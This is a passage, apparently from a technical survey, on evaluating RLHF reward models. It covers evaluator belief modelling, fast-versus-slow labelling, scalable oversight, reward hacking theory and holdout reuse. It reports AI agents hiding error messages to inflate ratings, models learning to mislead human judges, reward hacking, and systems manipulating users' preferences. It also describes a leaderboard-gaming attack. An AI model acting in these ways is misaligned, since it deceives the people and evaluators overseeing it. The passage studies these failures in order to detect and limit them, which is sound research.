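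Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this problem mathematically. Let s be what actually happened, O(s) the part an evaluator sees, and G the true value of each possible course of events. The evaluator has a belief B about what probably happened, given what she saw, and rates the result by its expected value:

$$G_{obs}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

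Standard RLHF then trains the policy to raise G_obs instead of G. In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log could mean that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried to install the software.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −6 and not trying 0. An evaluator who thinks there is a 30% chance that an empty log hides a failure rates the log at 0.3 × (−6), or −1.8. This is better than the rating for a visible failure, so the agent learns to hide its errors. It would stop only if the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than two-thirds likely. More time doesn't help, because studying an empty log for longer gives the evaluator no new information.

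Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better than the truly best policy because evaluators overestimate it more. Evaluators who are too suspicious cause overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, an agent may try to prove that it did the work by printing long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if what evaluators see depends on events in a fixed way, a policy that is best under standard RLHF but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

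Knowing exactly what evaluators believe doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose evaluators think both cases are equally likely and rate the log at 5. That rating fits a true value of 5 for each case, but it also fits 15 with suppression and −5 without, because both pairs average 5. A policy trained on the second pair would always suppress errors. Lang and colleagues tested four toy settings with a simulated evaluator, and standard RLHF learned the wrong behavior in all of them. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs fixed three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. A real developer would first have to find out what the evaluators believe.

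### A fast-versus-slow test

Developers can check whether a reward model has learned people's considered judgments or only their quick ones:

1. Draw a random sample of pairs that the reward model didn't train on. If possible, ask the people who wrote the prompts to judge them.
2. Collect a fast label for each pair under ordinary conditions.
3. Collect a slow label from the same person, with at least ten minutes, a search engine, and the full record of what the AI system did. For advice, wait until she knows how it turned out.
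4. Ask a control group to repeat their fast labels after the same delay, with no new information.
5. Score the reward model on the pairs where the fast and slow labels differ.

Suppose the slow labels differ from the fast labels on 120 of 500 pairs (24%). The reward model matches 350 of the fast labels, or 70%. On the 120 changed pairs, it matches the slow label 48 times and the fast label the other 72 times. Its accuracy against the slow labels is then (350 − 72 + 48)/500, or 65.2%. A developer who had only the fast labels would overestimate that accuracy by about 5 points.

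The control group is needed because people also change their minds for no reason, as they did on 32% of the repeated pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If the control group in the example changes 12% of its labels, roughly 60 of the 120 changes are probably wavering of this kind. In those pairs, either label is equally likely to come first, so any reward model matches the slow label about half the time, which accounts for 30 of the 48 matches. The other 18 come from the roughly 60 pairs where deliberation mattered, so the reward model matches considered judgment on only about 30% of those pairs. This estimate is rough, since people may waver less after thinking carefully.

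The developer should then check whether ten minutes was enough by giving people an hour, or a strong argument for the other answer, on a random subset of 100 pairs. If they change their slow labels more often than people do when asked again, the slow labels aren't yet a stable standard. If the changes keep favoring shorter or more cautious answers, even the slow labels probably understate how much people would prefer such answers. If nobody changes a label in the 100 pairs, up to about 4% of labels could still be unstable.

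Some people should see the evidence in reverse order, and a separate group should give only slow labels, so that they aren't committed to an earlier choice. If ten minutes each from three people is enough per pair, 500 pairs take 250 hours. Developers can reduce this by giving more time only to pairs that people find difficult, but they must still include a sample of pairs that look easy, because people often find a pair easy when they all make the same mistake about it.

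The test can't account for facts that nobody shows the evaluators, so a verdict may be stable only because everyone has read the same incomplete record. It also can't show what someone would conclude after years of experience, or after a change in her values that she wouldn't now endorse. And more time alone doesn't help a person judge an output she doesn't understand.

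## How can a reward model be judged on outputs people cannot evaluate?

Developers can test a reward model only indirectly on outputs people cannot evaluate, and each indirect test relies on an assumption that nobody can check on those outputs. For example, if annotators compare two 300-page proofs that they can't follow, their labels show which proof looks more convincing. A reward model could match every label without learning anything about which proof is valid.

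Developers have four main options when people cannot evaluate an output. They can give non-experts help and have experts check the results, look for contradictions in the reward model's judgments, combine experts who can each rule out one wrong answer, or train the reward model on easy cases and rely on it to generalize to hard ones.

### When approval rises and quality doesn't

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between approval and quality on tasks with known answers. In one task, a language model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. The 35 freelancers who judged the story answers had three minutes for each and could consult the story. The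 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely changed.

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Human error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Score from a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
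| Story questions | Score from a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the second row, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance. A reward model that reproduced their verdicts exactly would score 100% when tested against those verdicts but 41.5% against the answer key.

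The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so their effort had not dropped. But those programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, blame much of this on bugs. The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models never saw the stories. The policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so persuasion was the way left to score higher. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened stories, the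 policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

The retest covered only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a weak defense if the experiment is meant to represent ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the reward model the relevant text. It is stronger for outputs that nobody understands, because a reward model scoring them also lacks what it needs to tell right from wrong.

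### How persuasive are current systems?

The models in that experiment had 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested much stronger ones in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In a separate test with real money, an AI system raised donations by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

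The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. An AI system restricted to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. Without those limits, the systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had made things up.

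An annotator judging an unfamiliar output is in a similar position, because a policy can add claims faster than the annotator can check them. The comparison is inexact because participants were giving opinions on public policy, not grading answers, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Developers could therefore limit the length of the outputs that annotators compare and collect some labels after a delay, though a delay may make annotators forget good arguments.

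### Sandwiching: non-experts first, experts afterwards

Sandwiching tests a method of helping people judge AI outputs. It gets its name because the AI system is more capable than the non-experts who judge it but less capable than the experts who check their judgments.

1. Choose outputs that experts can judge and non-experts can't, such as advice on treating a rare disease.
2. Have non-experts label preference pairs with help from AI systems, which might answer questions, list flaws or debate each other.
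3. Have experts label the same pairs without seeing the non-experts' labels.
4. Fit a reward model to the non-experts' labels and score it against the experts' labels.

Suppose non-experts agree with experts on 60% of pairs without help and on 80% with it. The help has closed half the gap to full agreement, and a developer might use the same method on outputs that no expert can judge.

Accuracy can flatter a bad method, though. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says will be right 90% of the time without overseeing anything. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure instead how far a method favors truth-telling. They have an AI system argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, and record the probability that the judge gives to whichever answer it defended:

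$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

The agent score difference is the natural log of the probability that the judge believes the honest system, minus the natural log of the probability that it believes the lying one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

The experiment used 100 grade-school math problems, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Stronger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the answers, and a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, judged them. The results use a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2.

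| What the judge had to go on | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| A conversation with one AI system defending one answer | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate between two AI systems | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate helped the judge a little, but talking with a single adviser was much worse than no help, because it made the judge far more willing to believe a liar. This matters for sandwiching, since a single chat assistant is the simplest help to offer.

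People might not react as GPT-4o mini did. The experiment also used an answer key in place of experts, and the judge did well when given only the question, so these problems weren't really beyond it. Sandwiching in general assumes that help which works where experts can check the answers will also work where they can't. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a method might do well only in fields where the truth is available. A lie about grade-school arithmetic may be much easier to expose than a lie about a research result.

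### Consistency checks

A developer who can't tell whether a reward model's verdict is right may still notice that two of its verdicts contradict each other. For example, if a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one number is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general method. The method is to find a relation between inputs that guarantees a relation between their correct outputs, then search for inputs where the model's outputs break the second relation. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person and values each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning.

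Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's valuations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many continuations reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to cause contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random inputs can be misleading.

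For a reward model, the equivalent inputs might be a proof and the same proof with its variables renamed. Suppose the model compares 1,000 pairs of proofs, then compares them again after the renaming, and changes its pick on 60. In each of those 60 pairs, one of the two picks must be wrong, so at least 60 of the 2,000 picks (3%) are errors.

A consistency check can establish a minimum error rate for a reward model, but not a maximum. A reward model that always preferred the proof with more steps would never change its pick, but it might still be wrong half the time. Some consistency checks are also uninformative for reward models because each output gets a single score. A model that scores A above B and B above C must score A above C, so it cannot fail a test for that. An LLM judge that compares two outputs at a time could.

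Testing whether a reward model gives the same score after an edit assumes that the edit doesn't change the output's quality. Renaming a variable can't make a valid proof invalid, but rewording a condolence note can make it colder, so a reward model may be right to change its score.

### Experts who can only rule out one answer

Some questions cross so many specialties that no single expert can answer them, but an expert may still be able to rule out an answer, as when a cardiologist says that a patient's problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such exclusions. For each question with K possible answers, the developer picks one answer at random, asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct, and records the answer as excluded if the specialist says no.

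To test a reward model, let it choose the highest-scoring of the K answers, and count how often its choice is the excluded one. Call that share h and the model's true accuracy A. The model never picks the excluded answer when it is right. When it is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the random exclusion lands on that one with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

$$h = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A = 1-(K-1)h$$

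With four possible answers and a choice that matches the excluded answer 10% of the time, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. (With only two answers, excluding one is the same as choosing the other, so exclusions offer nothing new for an ordinary preference pair.)

Exclusions carry less information than full labels. At 70% accuracy, 400 exclusions give a confidence interval of about ±9 points, compared with ±4.5 points for 400 full labels. It would take about 1,540 exclusions to match the precision of 400 full labels.

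Yin and colleagues tested the formula on multiple-choice benchmarks, using 300 exclusions per run for most of them. On medical licensing questions, it estimated GPT-5 nano's accuracy at 92.7%, the same figure as all the full labels gave. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam, its estimates averaged 77.0%, against 78.0% from full labels, but the three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The formula did worst on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, where each exclusion gives very little information. It estimated 10.8%, against 19.4% from full labels. Combining exclusions with some full labels gave steadier estimates.

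The researchers generated the exclusions from answer keys, so these experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't show that real specialists would be reliable. If specialists wrongly rejected the correct answer 10% of the time when asked about it, the estimate in the example with four answers would fall from 70% to about 64%.

Choosing the exclusions non-randomly could do more damage. If specialists rule out only obviously absurd answers, a reward model will rarely pick one, and the formula will give an accuracy near 100% even if the model is often wrong. The method also needs a list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be divided up this way, as when engineers each confirm that a fault isn't in their own component, but a long proof has no such list.

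### From easy cases to hard ones

Developers can also train a reward model on problems whose answers people can check, then use it to score answers that people can't. This approach, known as easy-to-hard generalization, relies on answers being easier to evaluate than to produce.

Several rules may fit the easy cases equally well. In easy math problems, wrong answers are often messy and right ones tidy, so a reward model that checks each step and one that rewards a tidy layout could agree on nearly every pair. They would disagree on hard problems, where a strong policy writes tidy answers that are wrong.

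To estimate how well a reward model will judge outputs people cannot evaluate, a developer can train it on the easiest level of a checkable subject and test it on each harder level. If accuracy falls from 92% to 88% to 79% as the problems get harder, the reward model is unlikely to be reliable one level beyond the last one with an answer key. If accuracy stays flat, that is encouraging, but the next level may still contain a kind of mistake that none of the earlier levels did.

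In one test by Wen and colleagues, a detector's success on planted faults was a poor guide to how well it found faults that training produced. Other researchers had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a trivial example in which an AI system says whether it is helpful. The probe detected flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, with a ROC AUC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues adapted the method to detect wrong programs from their own model, which had become persuasive through training rather than sabotage, and it did little better than guessing. The test covered one detector on one small model, and the training code had cut about a third of the programming prompts short.

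Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere went further in 2025 and used no human labels. Their method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that a language model finds mutually predictable, meaning it can guess each label from the others. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The method can only bring out distinctions the model already makes. Labels for what most people believe may be as mutually predictable as labels for what is true, and on questions nobody can check, a developer would struggle to tell which set the search had found.

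### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written and that few people can evaluate. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

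Selection on that scale can leave the errors that look most like correct proofs. Suppose 700 of 4,000 attempts were correct, and screening let through all of them and 2% of the rest. Then 66 of the 766 remaining manuscripts, or about 9%, would be wrong.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that about half were published without full verification. The two figures may measure different things. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

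Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that rate counts only errors that someone found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Other experts had trouble judging the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Until an expert checks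 the proof, there is no more reason to trust ChatGPT's verdict than the manuscript.

The formally checked results can't, on their own, test whether a reward model that scores proofs detects mistakes. If every proof in the set is correct, a reward model that approves everything gets a perfect score. The developer also needs wrong proofs, and could make them by flipping a sign or dropping a condition in a checked one. Each original and its damaged copy would form a preference pair with a known label. The probe's failure is a reason for caution here too, since planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

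Even a formal check may not cover the text that the reward model reads. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two proofs. A "verified" label would then be true of the code but unproven for the paper. A formal statement can also leave out part of what its author meant, which is a separate problem.

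On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies modern physics. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were often convinced by wrong answers, so the committee's approval will be more informative if its members also publish which steps they checked and which they took on trust.

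## Does any standard escape being gamed?

A policy trained hard enough to satisfy any standard a developer can apply will eventually do so in ways nobody wanted. But developers control how much they optimize against a standard. A test whose results rarely influence training stays informative for much longer than one used to guide it, and a varied set of checks is harder to game than any one of them.

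### The regress argument

A critic who distrusts a reward model's labels can ask experts to relabel the pairs, then distrust the experts, and so on. The argument that this never ends has four premises:

1. A usable standard is a finite procedure. A person or a program applies it to an output and reaches a verdict in limited time.
2. Every finite procedure departs from intent on some outputs.
3. Strong optimization against a standard finds outputs on which it departs from intent.
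4. Developers optimize against whatever standard they adopt, either by training on it or by keeping the reward models that score best on it.

It follows that every gold standard is another proxy, and that checking it takes a further standard with the same weakness.

Any usable standard is almost certainly finite. Even when the standard is idealized judgment, developers work only with estimates of it, such as the label someone gives after ten minutes' thought.

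The generalization that every procedure departs from intent somewhere has apparent counterexamples. A calculator always gives the right product, so it departs from intent only when the user wanted something else, such as a hint. A standard could also match intent on every output in a small fixed set, but it is hard to show that it matches on outputs nobody has examined.

In experiments with gold reward models, quality rises and then falls as optimization continues, which supports the claim that optimization finds the gaps in a standard. But how soon this happens depends on how strongly the developer optimizes and how far the model must move to reach a gap. A developer can also choose to use a standard only for measurement, without optimizing against it.

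Even if all four premises hold, some proxies are much better than others. If annotators mislabel 20% of pairs and careful reviewers mislabel 5%, the reviewers' labels are still proxies, but a reward model fitted to them learns from fewer mistakes.

### Why behavior alone doesn't reveal what people want

Observing people more can't prove that a standard matches their intent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behavior and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior π, and any pair (p, R) fits it if p(R) = π.

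Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, there is some planner (a rule for turning goals into actions) that would produce that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behavior. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in all of them.

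The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Take a user who always picks the longer of two answers:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | She picks the answer she wants more |
| Short answers | She picks the answer she wants less |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer answer out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation of a person's choices by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, three kinds of explanation are among the simplest that predict every choice correctly: the person wants exactly what she does, she wants the opposite and always fails, or she wants nothing. They also prove that reversing both the goals and the planner of any explanation gives another that fits equally well and is about as simple.

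The reversed explanation has a realistic version that matters for reward models. Annotators who keep choosing confident answers may like confidence, or they may want accuracy and mistake confidence for it. The labels are the same in both cases. Bradley–Terry training assumes the first explanation, because its formula treats people as choosing what they want apart from random slips. In the Dawid–Skene method, the assumption that most raters do better than chance likewise decides between explanations that fit the same labels.

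Asking the annotators still requires assumptions, because their answers are more behavior to interpret. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same move. We could probably tell them apart by watching her when she knew Bob's cards, but only by relying on what we already assume about people.

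The result shows what observation can't rule out, but it doesn't make all the explanations equally believable. The simplicity proof depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. The paper also conjectures that the true explanation is much more complex than the silly ones, and supports this with qualitative arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's goals, so people must share assumptions that simplicity doesn't supply, and researchers could try to write these down.

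Each candidate standard already depends on an assumption of this kind. Developers who have experts relabel the data assume that experts make fewer mistakes, and those who give labelers more time assume that time improves judgment. They can defend these assumptions, but they can't derive them from labels alone.

### When can one reward safely replace another?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy's score could lower the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

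$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are unhackable if improving a policy according to one can never make it worse according to the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because leaving out the kitchen can turn a true difference into a tie but can't reverse it.

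The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises one reward while lowering the other. They prove that if all the action probabilities in the set can vary a little in every direction, as in the set of all randomized policies, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. This still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The result is more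 hopeful for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently, for instance by treating as tied some policies that the original function ranks as unequal.

A language model chooses its outputs at random, so the first result is the more relevant one. Take a prompt with three possible answers:

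| Answer | True value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The reward model ranks the answers correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But it gives the worse of two policies a higher score. A policy that always writes B has a true value of 4 and a score of 6, while one that writes A and C equally often has a true value of 5 and a score of 5. To avoid this, the reward model would have to get the relative sizes of the gaps between answers right, as well as their order. Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure that the sizes are right, because the gaps it learns only reflect how reliably people choose one answer over the other.

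Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the first claim but not the second. In the table, both columns rank A highest, so fully training the policy would do no harm. The definition of hackability counts every reversal, however small or unlikely, including cases where the proxy undervalues good behavior that training would never discover. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Their proofs also cover only finite environments in which the reward depends on the current situation and action.

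*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to practice. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, such as the policy before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, the table could include an answer D with a true value of −5 and a score of 12. If the reference policy writes D once in 1,000 tries and otherwise writes A, B and C equally often, the scores and true values have a correlation of about 0.97. But the policy that maximizes the score always writes D, so the average true value falls from about 4.7 to −5.

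By this definition, the reward model became hackable once D existed. A policy that always writes D has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the starting policy, so a developer who keeps the divergence well below that prevents complete collapse. A pairwise test on the starting policy's answers would rarely include D.

### A standard used only to measure

A developer can hold out a test set and use it only to check finished reward models. The policy then gets no reward for exploiting the test's mistakes. But if the developer changes the reward model in response to the results, information about the test leaks into the design.

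*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly a test set can become misleading when it is reused. The researchers generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the test set. Because the analyst used the test results to choose features, it picked ones that matched the test labels slightly too often by luck.

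#### How fast a hidden test wears out

The damage depends on how much feedback the developer receives. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the feedback could have taken N different forms, the chance of a misleading result is at most N times what it would be on a fresh test. For example, if a developer designs a reward model without seeing any results from a hidden set of 4,000 preference pairs, the chance that its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by 5 points is at most e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

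| Feedback the developer has already used | Possible forms | Highest possible chance of a 5-point overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0000002% |
| 10 pass-or-fail results | 1,024 | 0.0002% |
| 20 pass-or-fail results | About 1 million | 0.2% |
| 1 exact accuracy | 4,001 | 0.0008% |
| 2 exact accuracies | About 16 million | 3% |
| 3 exact accuracies | About 64 billion | No guarantee |

These are worst cases, and an honest developer will usually do much better. Still, two exact accuracies weaken the guarantee more than 20 pass-or-fail answers do.

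Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what an analyst learns about the hidden set. When the analyst asks how well something works, it compares the average on the training set with the average on the hidden set. If the two are close, it reports the training average, so the analyst learns only that the hidden average is close to it. If they differ, it reports the hidden average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting. When the researchers made 20 features informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

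#### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies public rankings in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. It describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item.

With 4,000 hidden pairs and exact scores, a vote built from 100 random submissions is about 54% accurate on the hidden set. Accuracy rises to about 57% with 400 submissions and about 61% with 1,000. On new pairs, the vote is right half the time. Its false lead over chance grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions double it.

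Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is 1 point and a team's best accuracy is 70%, a submission with 70.6% gets 70% back. Out of 1,000 random submissions, only about seven would set a new record even with no margin, so the attacker learns very little. With ordinary feedback, 100 times as many submissions make the worst-case error 10 times as large. Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the Ladder's error that rises by only about 11% when submissions go from 100 to 10,000 on a set this size.

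Honest competitors do far less damage than the attack. Blum and Hardt reanalyzed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a photo-quality contest on Kaggle and found little overfitting even under ordinary feedback. They suggest that people who use a hidden test only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already behaving like the Ladder.

The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A benchmark that publishes its labels lacks this protection because anyone can score as many versions as they like.

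Both methods keep the measured accuracy close to the accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, with labels from the same source. They don't correct mistakes that the annotators share, and the hidden pairs still go out of date as training changes the policy's answers.

### A verdict that settles intent by definition

If a user's verdict settles what she intended, no further standard is needed to check that verdict. But a reward model still has to predict her verdicts on outputs she hasn't judged, and it can get those wrong. A policy may also raise its score by influencing her verdict rather than improving its answers.

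Armstrong and Mindermann model an AI system that can either leave a person alone or replace her preferences with others that are easier to satisfy. The system can favor replacing them even if it assigns a very low probability to the new preferences being her real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising as a mild case, where a system shows people manipulative ads, the people buy the product, and the system infers that they really like it.

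Suppose a system can earn a total reward of 10 by a user's real preferences if it leaves her alone. If it instead induces preferences that are trivial to satisfy, it earns 100 by the induced preferences but only 6 by her real ones. A system that gives the induced preferences a 5% chance of being her real ones expects 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7 from changing her, which is more than the 10 from leaving her alone.

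Armstrong and Mindermann detect such a change by comparing what the person does afterwards with what would be best by her original preferences. This requires knowing the original preferences separately from her current verdict, so the verdict can't be the whole standard. Their definition also has no neutral starting point, so a system that fails to make an irrational person fully rational counts as overriding her preferences. They admit that their model doesn't capture ideas such as mental integrity.

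A developer could accept only verdicts that people give without manipulation. But someone would then have to distinguish manipulation from information, and any finite rule for that would also have gaps. These gaps matter because AI systems can already out-argue expert persuaders.

Developers can still make manipulation harder and easier to notice. They can collect judgments from people who didn't talk to the system during its training, and hide which system wrote each answer. They can randomly assign users to judge the same condolence note with or without chatting to the assistant first. If 70% approve after the chat and 50% without it, the chat produced part of the approval. The difference could come from useful information or from flattery, so the developer should read those chats before counting the extra approval as success.

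### Testing a measure that has no gold standard

Psychologists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. They call these things constructs, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its intended construct. They test it by working out what else should be true if the measure works, then checking. According to *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026), Cronbach and Meehl treated this in 1955 as continuing empirical work rather than a one-time certification.

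*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case in which such a test exposed a bad measure. Some U.S. health systems used models to choose patients for extra care. The models were supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they predicted future costs instead. Obermeyer and colleagues did not have to know any patient's true need to see that something was wrong. They found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy, and that only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less for the same level of need.

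The same comparison works for reward models. An evaluator can group answers by score, then check whether long and short answers with the same score satisfy users equally often. If short answers that score 3 satisfy 80% of users and long answers that score 3 satisfy only 65%, the reward model overrates long answers.

#### Predictions that could fail

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into several aspects and also include reliability, meaning that a measure gives stable results when what it measures hasn't changed. The table turns these ideas into predictions about a reward model meant to capture what users want from a general assistant.

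| Aspect | Prediction if the reward model works | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Copies trained with different random starting points rank answers alike | The copies often disagree on pairs where users have a clear favorite |
| Content: the measure covers everything relevant | Changing a correct medicine dose to a dangerous one lowers the score | The score barely moves |
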